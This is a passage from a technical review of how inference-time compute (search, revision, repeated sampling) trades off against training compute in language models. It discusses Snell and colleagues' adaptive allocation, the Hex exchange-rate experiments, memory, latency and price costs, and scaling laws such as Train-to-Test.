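With the same number of attempts, revising answers in sequence worked slightly better than sampling separate answers from the same fine-tuned model. A system can also combine the two by starting several separate chains of revisions. When a verifier chose the answer from 128 attempts, a single chain worked best for easy questions and a mixture worked best for harder ones. This fits the idea that revision makes local repairs to an answer that is nearly right, while separate attempts are more likely to try different approaches.

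The benefit of revision depended heavily on the training method. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues had the model generate its own revision sequences, stopped each at the first correct answer, and trained it on the successful ones. Additional revisions then substantially reduced its accuracy, although they had helped the other version, which started from the same pretrained model. The researchers suspect that the new data strengthened misleading patterns, so the model failed to learn how to revise.

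### Choosing the method for each question

Since no method was best at every level, Snell and colleagues proposed choosing one for each question. They call this "compute-optimal" scaling, though a clearer name is adaptive allocation, because the Chinchilla literature uses "compute-optimal" for the best division of a training budget. For a question q and a budget N, the best settings are

θ*(q, N) = argmax_θ E_{y ~ Target(θ, N, q)} [1(y = y*(q))]

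Here θ stands for the settings, such as the search method or the ratio of revisions to separate attempts. Target(θ, N, q) is the distribution of answers that those settings produce, y*(q) is the correct answer, and 1(...) equals 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The formula selects the settings most likely to give the correct answer within the budget.

No system can calculate the best settings for a new question, because it would need to know the answer. Snell and colleagues approximated them by choosing settings for each difficulty bin. They split the questions in each bin in half, found the best settings on one half and measured their accuracy on the other. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Every question had the same budget of samples. The method changed only how the system used those samples, and did not move compute from easy questions to hard ones. In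 *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead studied the trade-off between model size and the number of tokens generated.

| Method | Samples with adaptive allocation | Samples with best-of-N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a process reward model | 16 | 64 | Nearly equal accuracy |
| Revision | 64 | 256 | Higher accuracy with adaptive allocation |

For both search and revision, adaptive allocation used a quarter of the inference compute. The abstract gives the improvement as "more than 4×", but the detailed results support up to four times, and the discussion gives a range of two to four. For search, adaptive allocation lost some of its advantage at large budgets when the system used predicted difficulty. For revision, its accuracy kept rising at budgets where accuracy from separate sampling had levelled off.

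### Weaknesses in the design

The savings don't count the compute used to estimate difficulty. That estimate took 2,048 samples per question, while adaptive allocation saved 48 samples in the search example and 192 in the revision example. If every sample takes the same amount of compute, the estimate would use about 43 times as much compute as it saved for search and 11 times as much for revision. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that a system could use some of the same samples to answer the question, and that a model trained to predict difficulty from the question alone would use less compute. The fourfold saving therefore shows what would be possible if estimating difficulty took almost no compute. Niu and colleagues now list learned budget allocation, in which a model is trained to decide how much computation to use, as a separate research area.

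The bins are also small. When accuracy is near 50%, a result from 100 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the settings for each bin were chosen using only about 50 questions at a time. The large differences between easy and hard questions are more reliable than the exact choice of settings.

Both methods also needed extra training on 12,000 questions similar to those in the test. Part of the improvement the study credits to inference compute depends on this training, though it was small compared with pretraining. The original study tested only one model on one benchmark, in a subject where answers are easy to check.

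The ICLR version addresses some of these concerns. Snell and colleagues repeated the comparison of beam search and best-of-N with two more models, PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-M, and found broadly similar patterns across the difficulty levels. However, all three models belong to one family, and the benchmark was still MATH. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend beyond mathematics and other areas where answers are easy to verify. Their questions for future work include how the benefit of inference compute changes as pretraining grows, which a test of additivity would measure.

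The new version also counts the compute used to run the verifier, which doubles the inference compute of each method that uses one. The figure captions now compare 32 samples with 128 for search, and 128 with 512 for revision, but the main text still has the old numbers. The fourfold ratio is unchanged because both sides of each comparison use a verifier. Majority voting doesn't need one, so it now looks better relative to the other methods. A small replication, *Reproduce the inference time scaling exp* (2024), likewise found that majority voting sometimes performed slightly better for the compute used than weighted best-of-N, because scoring many candidates takes a lot of compute.

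### Replications with open models

The revised paper cites two independent replications. One of them, *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (Hugging Face, 2024), by Beeching, Tunstall and Rush, applied the search methods to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same 500 MATH questions and up to 256 samples. Beam search was even more efficient than in the original study, matching best-of-N with 16 samples when it used 4, and best-of-N with 256 when it used 16. As Snell and colleagues had found, it did worse than best-of-N on easy questions at large budgets. But it consistently improved results on difficulty levels 3 to 5, including the hardest questions, where PaLM 2-S* had made almost no progress.

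Hugging Face also found a reason for the losses at large budgets. When one step received a very high score, all the surviving candidates soon descended from it, and the search stopped exploring alternatives. Their remedy, diverse verifier tree search, splits the budget among separate searches so that candidates from one cannot displace those from another. It improved results on easy and medium questions at large budgets, but ordinary beam search remained better at small budgets.

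Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, ran a much broader test with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, several process reward models, and two mathematics benchmarks. They confirmed that the best method depends on question difficulty, but found that it also depends on model size. Models below 7 billion parameters did best with best-of-N on easy questions and beam search on harder ones. For models with 72 billion parameters, best-of-N worked best at every level of difficulty. A rule that Snell and colleagues derived from one model may therefore not apply to a larger one.

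The choice of verifier mattered just as much. Snell and colleagues had trained their verifier on solutions by the model it would guide, whereas Liu and colleagues used existing verifiers trained on other models' solutions. With some of these, search did worse than a majority vote. The same model also wrote solutions of very different lengths when guided by two different verifiers, so one search used nearly twice as many tokens as the other at the same nominal budget. Searches with the same number of samples can therefore differ greatly in inference compute.

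Liu and colleagues also criticise the use of five equal bins. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model solved 76% of the MATH questions at least 80% of the time, so at least three of its five bins would contain only such questions. Liu and colleagues instead used fixed thresholds, and called a question easy if the model's success rate was above 50%, medium if it was between 10% and 50%, and hard if it was below 10%. Fixed thresholds make it possible to compare "hard" questions across models.

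Their results for the Qwen2.5 models also give a rough test of additivity. The table shows accuracy on the 500 MATH questions, and its last two columns compare adaptive allocation with a single attempt.

| Model size (parameters) | One attempt | Majority vote | Adaptive allocation | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 44.8 | 65% |
| 3 billion | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 23.6 | 66% |
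| 7 billion | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 14.2 | 61% |
| 32 billion | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 8.2 | 47% |
| 72 billion | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 8.0 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that inference compute helps weak models much more than strong ones, which is true in percentage points. But the share of errors removed is almost constant for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so over that range model size and inference method have nearly additive effects on the logarithm of the error rate. The share falls to about half for the two largest models.

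With adaptive allocation, every model from 7 billion parameters upwards scored between 90% and 92%. This suggests a common limit, perhaps set by the verifier, so the fall may have little to do with the models themselves. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter verifier, but only 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of the training compute behind these results therefore went into the verifier, and the size of the model that writes the answers doesn't reflect that part.

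Later work has reduced the need for special training. In *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the same model writes several answers, checks each one, and revises those it judges to be wrong. A majority vote then determines the final answer. The method uses only prompts, without fine-tuning or a separate verifier. On six benchmarks covering planning, reasoning, mathematics and programming, SETS improved accuracy by up to 10.9% over methods such as plain majority voting and revising a single answer. Chen and colleagues attribute this improvement to newer models' greater ability to check and correct their own work. If they are right, better training has made revision useful where it once helped little, so the benefit of this kind of inference compute depends on the model's training.

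### MATH scores since the study

Even with the best methods, PaLM 2-S* answered no more than roughly 45% of the questions correctly in these experiments. By early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8% on the same 500 questions and DeepSeek-R1 had reached 97.3%, according to the scores that Liu and colleagues collected. Both models write long reasoning before they answer, so these scores reflect more inference compute as well as different training.

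The newer scores also show that a language model can solve most of the level 5 questions, where search and revision failed with PaLM 2-S*. DeepSeek-R1 missed about 14 of the 500 questions. Even if all of those were among the 95 that were hardest for PaLM 2-S*, DeepSeek-R1 solved more than 80 of the 95.

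## How much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute

The exchange rate between training and inference compute is the factor by which inference compute must grow to make up for a given cut in training compute. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 15 times as much inference compute to perform equally well, the exchange rate for a tenfold cut is 15. Researchers have estimated such rates for board games, mathematics, programming and science questions. Many estimates for a tenfold cut lie between 10 and 100, but they hold only over limited ranges and change when resource use is measured in time, memory or money instead of FLOPs.

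### The Hex experiment

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself, to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations, running the network once per node. The inference compute per move therefore depends on the number of nodes, which can be changed after training.

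Jones trained every network with trees of 64 nodes and saved snapshots during training, then had selected snapshots for the 9×9 board each play at a range of tree sizes, from 1 to 512 nodes. Jones measured strength in Elo, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins, and set perfect play at zero. At equal strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the inference compute needed by a factor of about 15.

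Jones plotted the logarithm of training compute T against the logarithm of inference compute I. Agents of equal strength lay along straight lines, and one exchange rate fitted all the lines, so they were parallel. Each line has the equation

1.18 log T + log I = c

where 1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15. A stronger set of agents has a larger c, so strength S depends on T and I only through this sum, and S = φ(1.18 log T + log I) for some increasing function φ. Undoing φ gives

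φ⁻¹(S) = 1.18 log T + log I

This has the additive form g(T) + h(I), so straight, parallel lines imply that the two budgets are additive after rescaling strength. If the slope varied with strength, there would generally be no such rescaling. Curved lines can also fit this form, because g and h don't have to be logarithms.

The pattern stops at a tree with a single node, the smallest possible search. It also weakens for large trees, because each snapshot's strength follows an S-shaped curve as the tree grows, and no agent can do better than perfect play.

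Epoch AI, a research group, repeated and extended the experiment in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson. They fitted the law

Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M)

where C is training compute, M is the number of nodes, and σ₁ and σ₂ are S-shaped curves. The law is additive in Elo itself, with no rescaling, but its exchange rate is not constant. For weak agents, a tenfold cut in training compute took about 40 times as much search to offset. Near perfect play, a 40-fold cut in training compute took only about 13 times as much search. At perfect play the trade-off disappeared, and a single combination of the two budgets needed the least of both. A constant exchange rate is therefore a stronger claim than additivity.

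Jones had thought of inference compute as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that it could so easily replace training compute. Jones suggests this is because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

Jones also noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of its games. The same win rate occurs in a game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In that game, Elo rises with the logarithm of the number of draws, so if training and search each multiplied the number of draws, their effects on Elo would add, much as extra attempts do in repeated sampling. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

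Other games are less regular. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero agents on four games with a fixed search of 300 steps per move. In Connect Four and Pentago, strength rose as a power of network size and training compute. In Checkers and Oware, it rose only up to a certain network size, after which larger networks played worse. These larger networks learned more about common endgame positions, which matter less, and lost accuracy on important early ones. In that range, the extra training compute used for a larger network does not replace any search.

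### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues compared their small model with the larger one at the same total compute for training and inference combined. The result therefore depends on how much people will use the model.

Suppose the small model has N parameters. Pretraining on Dp tokens takes 6NDp FLOPs, and generating Di tokens over the model's lifetime, with one answer per question, takes 2NDi. A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same data and generating as many tokens, takes M times as much compute for both. If the small model instead uses k times its original inference compute, the two totals are equal when

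6NDp + 2kNDi = M(6NDp + 2NDi)

Subtracting 6NDp from both sides and dividing by 2NDi gives

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R = Di/Dp, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens. The first term, M, reflects the small model's lower cost per token. The second is the saving on training, spread over all the tokens the model will generate, so it shrinks as use grows. When lifetime inference takes as much compute as training (R = 3), k is 2M − 1.

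Snell and colleagues set M at about 14 and tried three values of R.

| R | Inference as a share of the larger model's total compute | Inference compute allowed to the small model, k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5% | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 21% | 63 times |
| 22 | 88% | 16 times |

These factors correspond closely to budgets of 256, 64 and 16 samples. At the two lower values of R, the small model generally did better on difficulty levels 1 to 3, and sometimes on level 4. At R = 22, the larger model generally did better on harder questions, but the small model with revision still did better on easy ones. On level 5, the larger model usually did better. Snell and colleagues conclude that training compute and inference compute cannot be exchanged one for one.

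The experiment bounds the exchange rate but doesn't measure it directly. Each sample from the small model takes a fourteenth as many FLOPs as an answer of the same length from the larger one, so 16 samples use about 1.1 times as much inference compute per question as the larger model's single answer, and 258 use about 18 times as much. In Hex, making up for a 14-fold cut in training compute would take about 22 times as much inference compute. Inference compute therefore replaced training compute at a much better rate on easy mathematics questions than in Hex, though 18 times as much was usually not enough on the hardest mathematics questions.

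A mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly implies that drawing more candidate answers is a better use of compute than training on more examples when the task is easy enough and the reward model that selects among the candidates is accurate. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Three features of Snell's comparison limit what it can establish. The first is that the larger model had more parameters but no more training data. If the small model starts near the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters, a better use of 14 times the training compute is to multiply both by √14, or about 3.7. The resulting model would also take only 3.7 times as much compute per token, so the small model's allowance would become

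k = 3.7 + 39/R

At R = 22, the allowance falls from 16 to 5.5. At R = 0.16 it hardly changes, falling from 258 to 247, but the small model would be compared with a stronger model. The small model may not have been the best choice for its own budget either, since Roberts and colleagues found that developers who plan to draw many samples should train smaller models on more data.

The larger model also gave only one greedy answer, choosing the most probable token at each step, with no search, revision or voting. When R is 0.16, inference makes up only 5% of its total compute, so drawing four answers would have raised the total by about 15%. A developer with that budget would probably combine a larger model with extra inference, which the experiment didn't test.

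Finally, the method's settings were chosen using oracle difficulty bins, and the formula for k leaves out the compute a deployed system would need to estimate difficulty.

### Estimates for different techniques

The Epoch AI report also covered other ways of exchanging training compute for inference compute. The table gives the largest range over which each one worked reasonably well, which Villalobos and Atkinson defined as a marginal exchange rate better than 6 to 1. They measured these ranges in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which the table converts to ordinary multiples.

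| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times |
| Tree search (Hex) | 40 times | 40 times |
| Pruning | About 10 times | About 10 times |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Repeated sampling with expensive checking | 10 times | 28 times |

Overtraining and pruning use extra training compute to reduce inference compute, the reverse of sampling. Pruning removes the weights closest to zero and retrains the network, usually over many rounds. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, reaching a tenth of the original size takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. In the largest image models in the data, pruning cut inference compute by a factor of about ten without reducing performance.

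The two sampling estimates come mainly from AlphaCode, a 2022 programming system from DeepMind. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, it had to filter its samples first, and drawing more samples eventually stopped helping. In that setting, 28 times more inference compute made up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Epoch AI estimated that with unlimited attempts, a million times more inference compute could replace 1,000 times more training compute.

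That last estimate is weak. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated their curve over twice the range of the data, and they have low confidence in the result. In similar data from Minerva, a mathematics model, extra samples eventually stopped helping even without a limit on attempts.

From this they derived rules of thumb for language models of the time. On most tasks, they expected that 10 to 100 times more inference compute could replace a tenfold increase in training compute. For tasks with a sequence of reasoning steps, they expected that 100 to 1,000 times more could replace a hundredfold increase. Neither rule covers questions that depend on specific facts, because a model that never learned a fact usually can't work it out with more inference compute.

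Combining techniques can extend the range of this tradeoff. In Hex, varying both network size and search tree size gave a range close to the sum of their separate ranges, measured in orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson think this is unusual, because many techniques work in the same way. Overtraining and pruning, for example, both shrink the model. The two researchers had too little data to estimate an exchange rate for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, although most leading models now use it.

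### The GPQA-Diamond comparison

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used published test results, many of them for reasoning models, to estimate the rate at which inference compute replaces training compute. The main benchmark was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by estimated training compute, averaged the ten best scores in each range of token use, and found how many tokens each group needed to score 70%.

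Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs needed a total of 1.6 million tokens for the whole benchmark, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOPs needed 111,300. The ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, although the post gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within Epoch AI's range of one to two orders of magnitude for most language tasks.

The match with the factor of 15 in Hex is a coincidence, because this comparison counts tokens instead of FLOPs. Models with more training compute tend to be larger, so they use more compute per token. If parameters and data grow in equal proportion, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters. The exchange rate in FLOPs would then be about 4.6. Some of these models use only part of their network for each token, and many are overtrained, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

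Besides differing in training compute, the models were also made by different developers at different times, and newer ones tend to score higher with the same number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the training compute of most closed models is an estimate, uncertain enough to affect the ratio. The comparison is useful as a rough check on current models, but it can't isolate the effect of training compute as the Hex experiment did.

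A second comparison in the same post avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one used about nine times as much training compute. Both can run at low or high reasoning effort, so each benchmark compares two levels of training compute at two levels of reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it also gained about five times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations that require tool use, the smaller model gained more.

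Measured in percentage points, more training compute raises the gain from inference compute on some benchmarks and lowers it on others. With only two levels of each budget, measuring performance on a different scale could often remove this interaction.

### Dividing a total budget

An exchange rate also determines how much compute a developer should put into training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works this out for a case in which cutting training compute by β orders of magnitude requires α orders of magnitude more inference compute. If T is training compute and I is total inference compute over the model's lifetime, all combinations of the form

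(10^(−βt) T, 10^(αt) I)

give equal performance. The cheapest combination is the one where a small change in t leaves the total unchanged. Setting the derivative of the total to zero at t = 0 gives αI = βT, so training should take a share α/(α + β) of the budget.

With the Hex exchange rate (β = 1, α = 1.18), the best division of compute is 54% for training and 46% for inference. If a tenfold cut in training compute required 100 times as much inference compute, the best division would be two-thirds for training and one-third for inference. Only a very lopsided exchange rate would justify using ten times as much compute for one as for the other. If α and β are equal, a developer who uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could get the same performance by using 10 for each, which is about a fifth as much compute in total.

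This calculation assumes that the trade-off holds around the developer's current budgets and that the developer can predict demand. The first assumption fails for Snell's level 5 questions, where more inference compute barely helped. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers might run out of known ways to save inference compute while inference still takes up most of the budget.

*There Is No Free Loop* (2026) describes a case in which using more inference compute saved almost no training compute. A looped model runs some of its layers more than once for each token, which adds compute but no parameters. For a model with 0.8 billion parameters, after about 5 billion tokens of further training, an ordinary version needed 18% more training tokens to match the looped one. But looping raised training compute by 16% in FLOPs and training time by 19%, so there was almost no saving to offset the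 extra compute the looped model uses for every token it generates. The benefit was still growing with training. The looped model started out behind, but after 1.5 billion tokens the ordinary version needed 10% more tokens to match it.

### Memory as the cost

FLOPs are a convenient measure, but a chip that generates text often spends more time moving data than doing arithmetic. For each new token, it has to read the model's parameters and the KV cache, which stores the results that attention needs from every earlier token. The cache grows with each token, so the chip has more and more data to read per token as an answer gets longer.

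Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, included this memory traffic in a new measure of cost. For one answer of L tokens and a short question, their cost is approximately

2PL + rDL² + I·D·L²

Here P is the number of parameters, D is the cache size per token, r depends on how the attention layers share the cache, and I is the amount of arithmetic the chip could do in the time it takes to read a unit of memory. The formula leaves out reading the parameters because a busy server answers many questions at once and reads the parameters once for all of them. Each question has its own cache, however, which the server has to read separately. For answers longer than about 4,000 tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as the arithmetic with the parameters.

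This changes the comparison between small and large models, because small models don't have proportionally small caches. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by only 18%. If we count only arithmetic with the parameters, generating 8,000 tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model takes about the same resources as generating 24,000 with a 4-billion-parameter one. If we also count memory traffic, the equivalent is only 9,000 tokens, so the smaller model can no longer make up for its size by generating many more tokens with the same resources.

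Sadhukhan and colleagues found that, for Qwen3 models below about 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger model was a better use of resources than longer reasoning or more attempts. Above that size, extra inference compute became worthwhile. For a family of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the threshold was 7 billion parameters. Under the new measure, the exchange rate is therefore much less favourable to small models, although they varied model size and did not isolate training compute.

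Both thresholds depend on the attention method and the hardware. With sparse attention, the model reads only part of the cache for each new token, so small models become competitive again over a wider range. The formula also assumes a large shared server. On a personal computer that handles one question at a time, reading the parameters can take most of the runtime, which favours small models.

The amount of memory a system needs is a separate constraint from memory traffic. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models in about 1,700 configurations, varying model size, numerical precision, reasoning length and the number of answers. When the weights took up less than about 4.2 GB, using extra memory for a larger or more precise model improved accuracy more than using it for longer reasoning. For example, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 6,000 tokens of reasoning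 beat a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 18,000, although both needed about 2.6 GB. Above 4.2 GB, longer reasoning was the better use of extra memory until accuracy levelled off.

More recent work supports the emphasis on memory but shows that memory isn't always what limits speed. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), the cache becomes the largest cost of running a model as its reasoning gets longer. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports measurements on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. An 8-billion-parameter model used about 85% of the available memory bandwidth, so memory traffic limited its speed. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, spent its time mainly on coordinating the chips and routing data between them. A formula based on arithmetic and memory traffic would leave out that time.

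### Time as the cost

The same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time to generate. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote over shorter chains generated in parallel. With a 32-billion-parameter model on the MATH questions, voting needed about nine times as many tokens to reach 83% accuracy but was 1.6 times as fast.

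Generating several answers in parallel adds little delay because the chip reads the parameters once per step and uses them for all the answers. Going from 1 to 16 parallel answers raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points with almost no delay. By 64 answers, the accuracy gains were small, and the growing caches had begun to slow the system down. These results are for a system with few users. On a busy server, other people's questions would already be using the spare capacity, so the extra answers would add more delay.

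Adding chips is a less effective way to save time. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* that dividing a 14-billion-parameter model among four chips made it only 1.7 times faster on average, so each token took about 2.4 times as much chip time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on several chips than on one.

When a model uses outside tools, the time spent waiting for them can matter more than the model's own computation. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of six sizes on text adventure games with time limits, adding artificial delays to simulate slow tools. With no delay and limits of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models at one of the four games, *Detective*, because it could make more moves. With a delay of about 50 seconds per move, all the models made a similar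 number of moves, and the 32-billion-parameter model did best at all four games.

Slow tools therefore remove the small model's main advantage, since it can't use its faster generation to make more attempts. Models of 4 billion parameters or fewer did worse than the larger ones at every tool delay, even the shortest, so a minimum level of ability mattered more than the number of moves.

### Money as the cost

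Prices give another exchange rate. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) estimated the cost of answering MATH questions at May 2026 prices. A million answers cost about $60 with Llama 3.1-8B and $1,399 with DeepSeek-V3, so one answer from the larger model cost about as much as 23 from the smaller one. DeepSeek's output tokens were 17 times as expensive, and its answers were longer. DeepSeek answered 81.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.5% for Llama. Whether 23 attempts could close that gap depends on how Llama's failures are spread across the questions and on whether a verifier can identify the correct answers.

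A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per answer. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano on tool-use tasks, despite its lower list price. Qwen split the same text into about twice as many tokens and wrote longer replies. On medical questions, *Medmarks* (2026) found that the best open model, GLM-4.7, cost more per query than the most cost-efficient closed models, which also scored higher. The estimate for open models assumed a price of $2 per hour for each Nvidia H100 chip.

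These prices also change quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data gave factors from 27 to 32,000. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and part from better models that need fewer tokens. An exchange rate in dollars therefore mixes the effects of training and inference compute with those of technical progress, and can go out of date within months.

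## Scaling laws that cover training and sampling together

An exchange rate compares models that already exist. A developer who has not yet trained a model also has to choose its number of parameters, the amount of training data and how many attempts it will make at each question. The Chinchilla law covers only parameters and data. Some later laws only add the compute needed to run the model to the total, while others also account for how much that compute improves accuracy.

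### Counting the cost of serving a model

Inference can take more compute than training over a model's lifetime. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite figures from Google, which attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 to inference. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore looked for the model that reaches a given loss ℓ with the least compute for training and inference combined. They minimise

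6ND + 2N·D_inf, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ

where L(N, D) is the Chinchilla loss for N parameters and D training tokens, and D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime.

Training a smaller model on more data can reduce the total compute used for training and inference. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data would reach the same loss with 28% less total compute. Training would take about 29% more compute, but each token served would take 55% less. The change is small when demand is low. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens served, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.18 times as much data.

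Counting money instead of FLOPs strengthens the case for small models, because chips use much less of their arithmetic capacity when generating text than when training. Sardana and colleagues assumed 1% in generation and 50% in training. Under those assumptions, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that serves 2 trillion tokens needs only 1.3% more FLOPs than the minimum for its quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality.

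These calculations use the Chinchilla formula at ratios of data to parameters far above those it was fitted to. To check it, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, and up to the highest ratios they tested for the others. But it fell more slowly than the formula predicted when fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios, so laws fitted to such runs overstate the value of overtraining.

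The method also requires forecasting demand before training starts, and it treats parameter count as the only model property that affects inference compute per token. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) calls the approach impractical and points out that Qwen2.5-1.5B generates more tokens per second than the smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

Sardana and colleagues assume one answer per request, so inference compute raises the cost without improving any answer. A developer who plans to sample repeatedly needs a scaling law in which extra attempts raise performance as well as cost.

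### The Train-to-Test law

Roberts and colleagues proposed such a law in April 2026, under the name Train-to-Test. It has two forms. The first adds a term for the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of −log pass@k over the questions in a task. The formula assumes that training and sampling have additive effects on L, since k appears in a separate term.

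That assumption is reasonable when success is rare. If a model solves a question with a small probability p, and kp is also small, then pass@k is close to kp and

−ln pass@k ≈ −ln p − ln k

Training changes only the first term and sampling changes only the second. As pass@k approaches 100%, the approximation fails, and a better-trained model has less to gain from further attempts.

The second form predicts pass@k itself. It uses the Chinchilla loss L(N, D) to predict how success rates vary across questions. The average success rate μ is an S-shaped function of that loss. A second quantity, ν, measures how tightly the success rates cluster around the average, and equals exp(θ₃ + θ₄L(N, D)), where θ₃ and θ₄ are fitted constants. Success rates then follow a Beta distribution with parameters a = μν and b = (1 − μ)ν, which gives

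pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b)

where B is the Beta function, a standard integral. For large k, the failure rate falls roughly as k^(−a). Training changes a, so it changes how quickly extra attempts reduce failures, and the two budgets interact. Suppose ν stays at 2 while training raises the average success rate from 10% to 30%. Then a rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and a tenfold increase in attempts eventually cuts failures by 75% instead of 37%.

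Roberts and colleagues fitted both forms to 85 existing models with ordinary amounts of training data and used the fits to predict the results of 21 overtrained models. The additive form had an average relative error of 2.8% and the Beta form 8.4%, and both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved. Sardana's experiments showed the same bias in laws fitted to ordinary ratios of data to parameters, which suggests that the bias comes from fitting to such ratios.

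The smaller error is weak evidence for additivity, because the two forms predict different quantities. If pass@k is 5%, then −ln pass@k is about 3.0, and a 2.8% error in that logarithm changes pass@k by almost 9%. On many of the tasks, pass@k also stayed below 10%, where additivity on this scale is a good approximation anyway.

### Why a fixed sampling budget favours small models

Roberts and colleagues limit both training compute (6ND) and inference compute per token of answer (2Nk), where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and k is the number of attempts. Under the second limit, smaller models can make more attempts. With 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token, a model with 37 million parameters can make 27 attempts, while one with 901 million can make only about one.

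The additive law shows how this changes the best model size. Replacing D with C_train/6N and k with C_inf/2N, where C_train and C_inf are the two budgets, leaves N as the only choice. At the best N,

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

The left side is the benefit of a slightly larger model, and the right side is the loss from having less training data and fewer attempts. Chinchilla's optimum satisfies the same equation without the last term. Since the left side falls as N grows and the right side rises, including that term moves the balance to a smaller N. With training compute fixed, a smaller model trains on more data, so the optimal model is overtrained by Chinchilla's standard.

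If the developer fixed k instead of the inference budget, the last term would disappear and the optimum would again be Chinchilla's. Under the additive law, the only reason to overtrain is therefore that smaller models can make more attempts with the same compute.

A larger inference budget does not necessarily require more overtraining. It raises k for every model size, which shrinks the last term and moves the optimum back towards Chinchilla's. Roberts and colleagues found that, in practice, the recommended amount of overtraining changed little with the inference budget.

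Because the two limits are separate, the law doesn't determine how to divide compute between training and inference. That depends on how many questions the model will answer. If answering every question once over the model's lifetime takes Q tokens in total, then with k attempts per question the combined compute would be 6ND + 2NkQ. Minimising this total at a given pass@k would account for both demand, as Sardana does, and repeated sampling, as Roberts does.

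### The overtraining experiment

The full set of 106 models ranged from 5 million to 901 million parameters and from 50 million to 120 billion training tokens. Roberts and colleagues tested them on eight tasks. Four were public benchmarks, including two sets of school science questions and LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The other four were sets of short questions that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to test knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and spatial reasoning.

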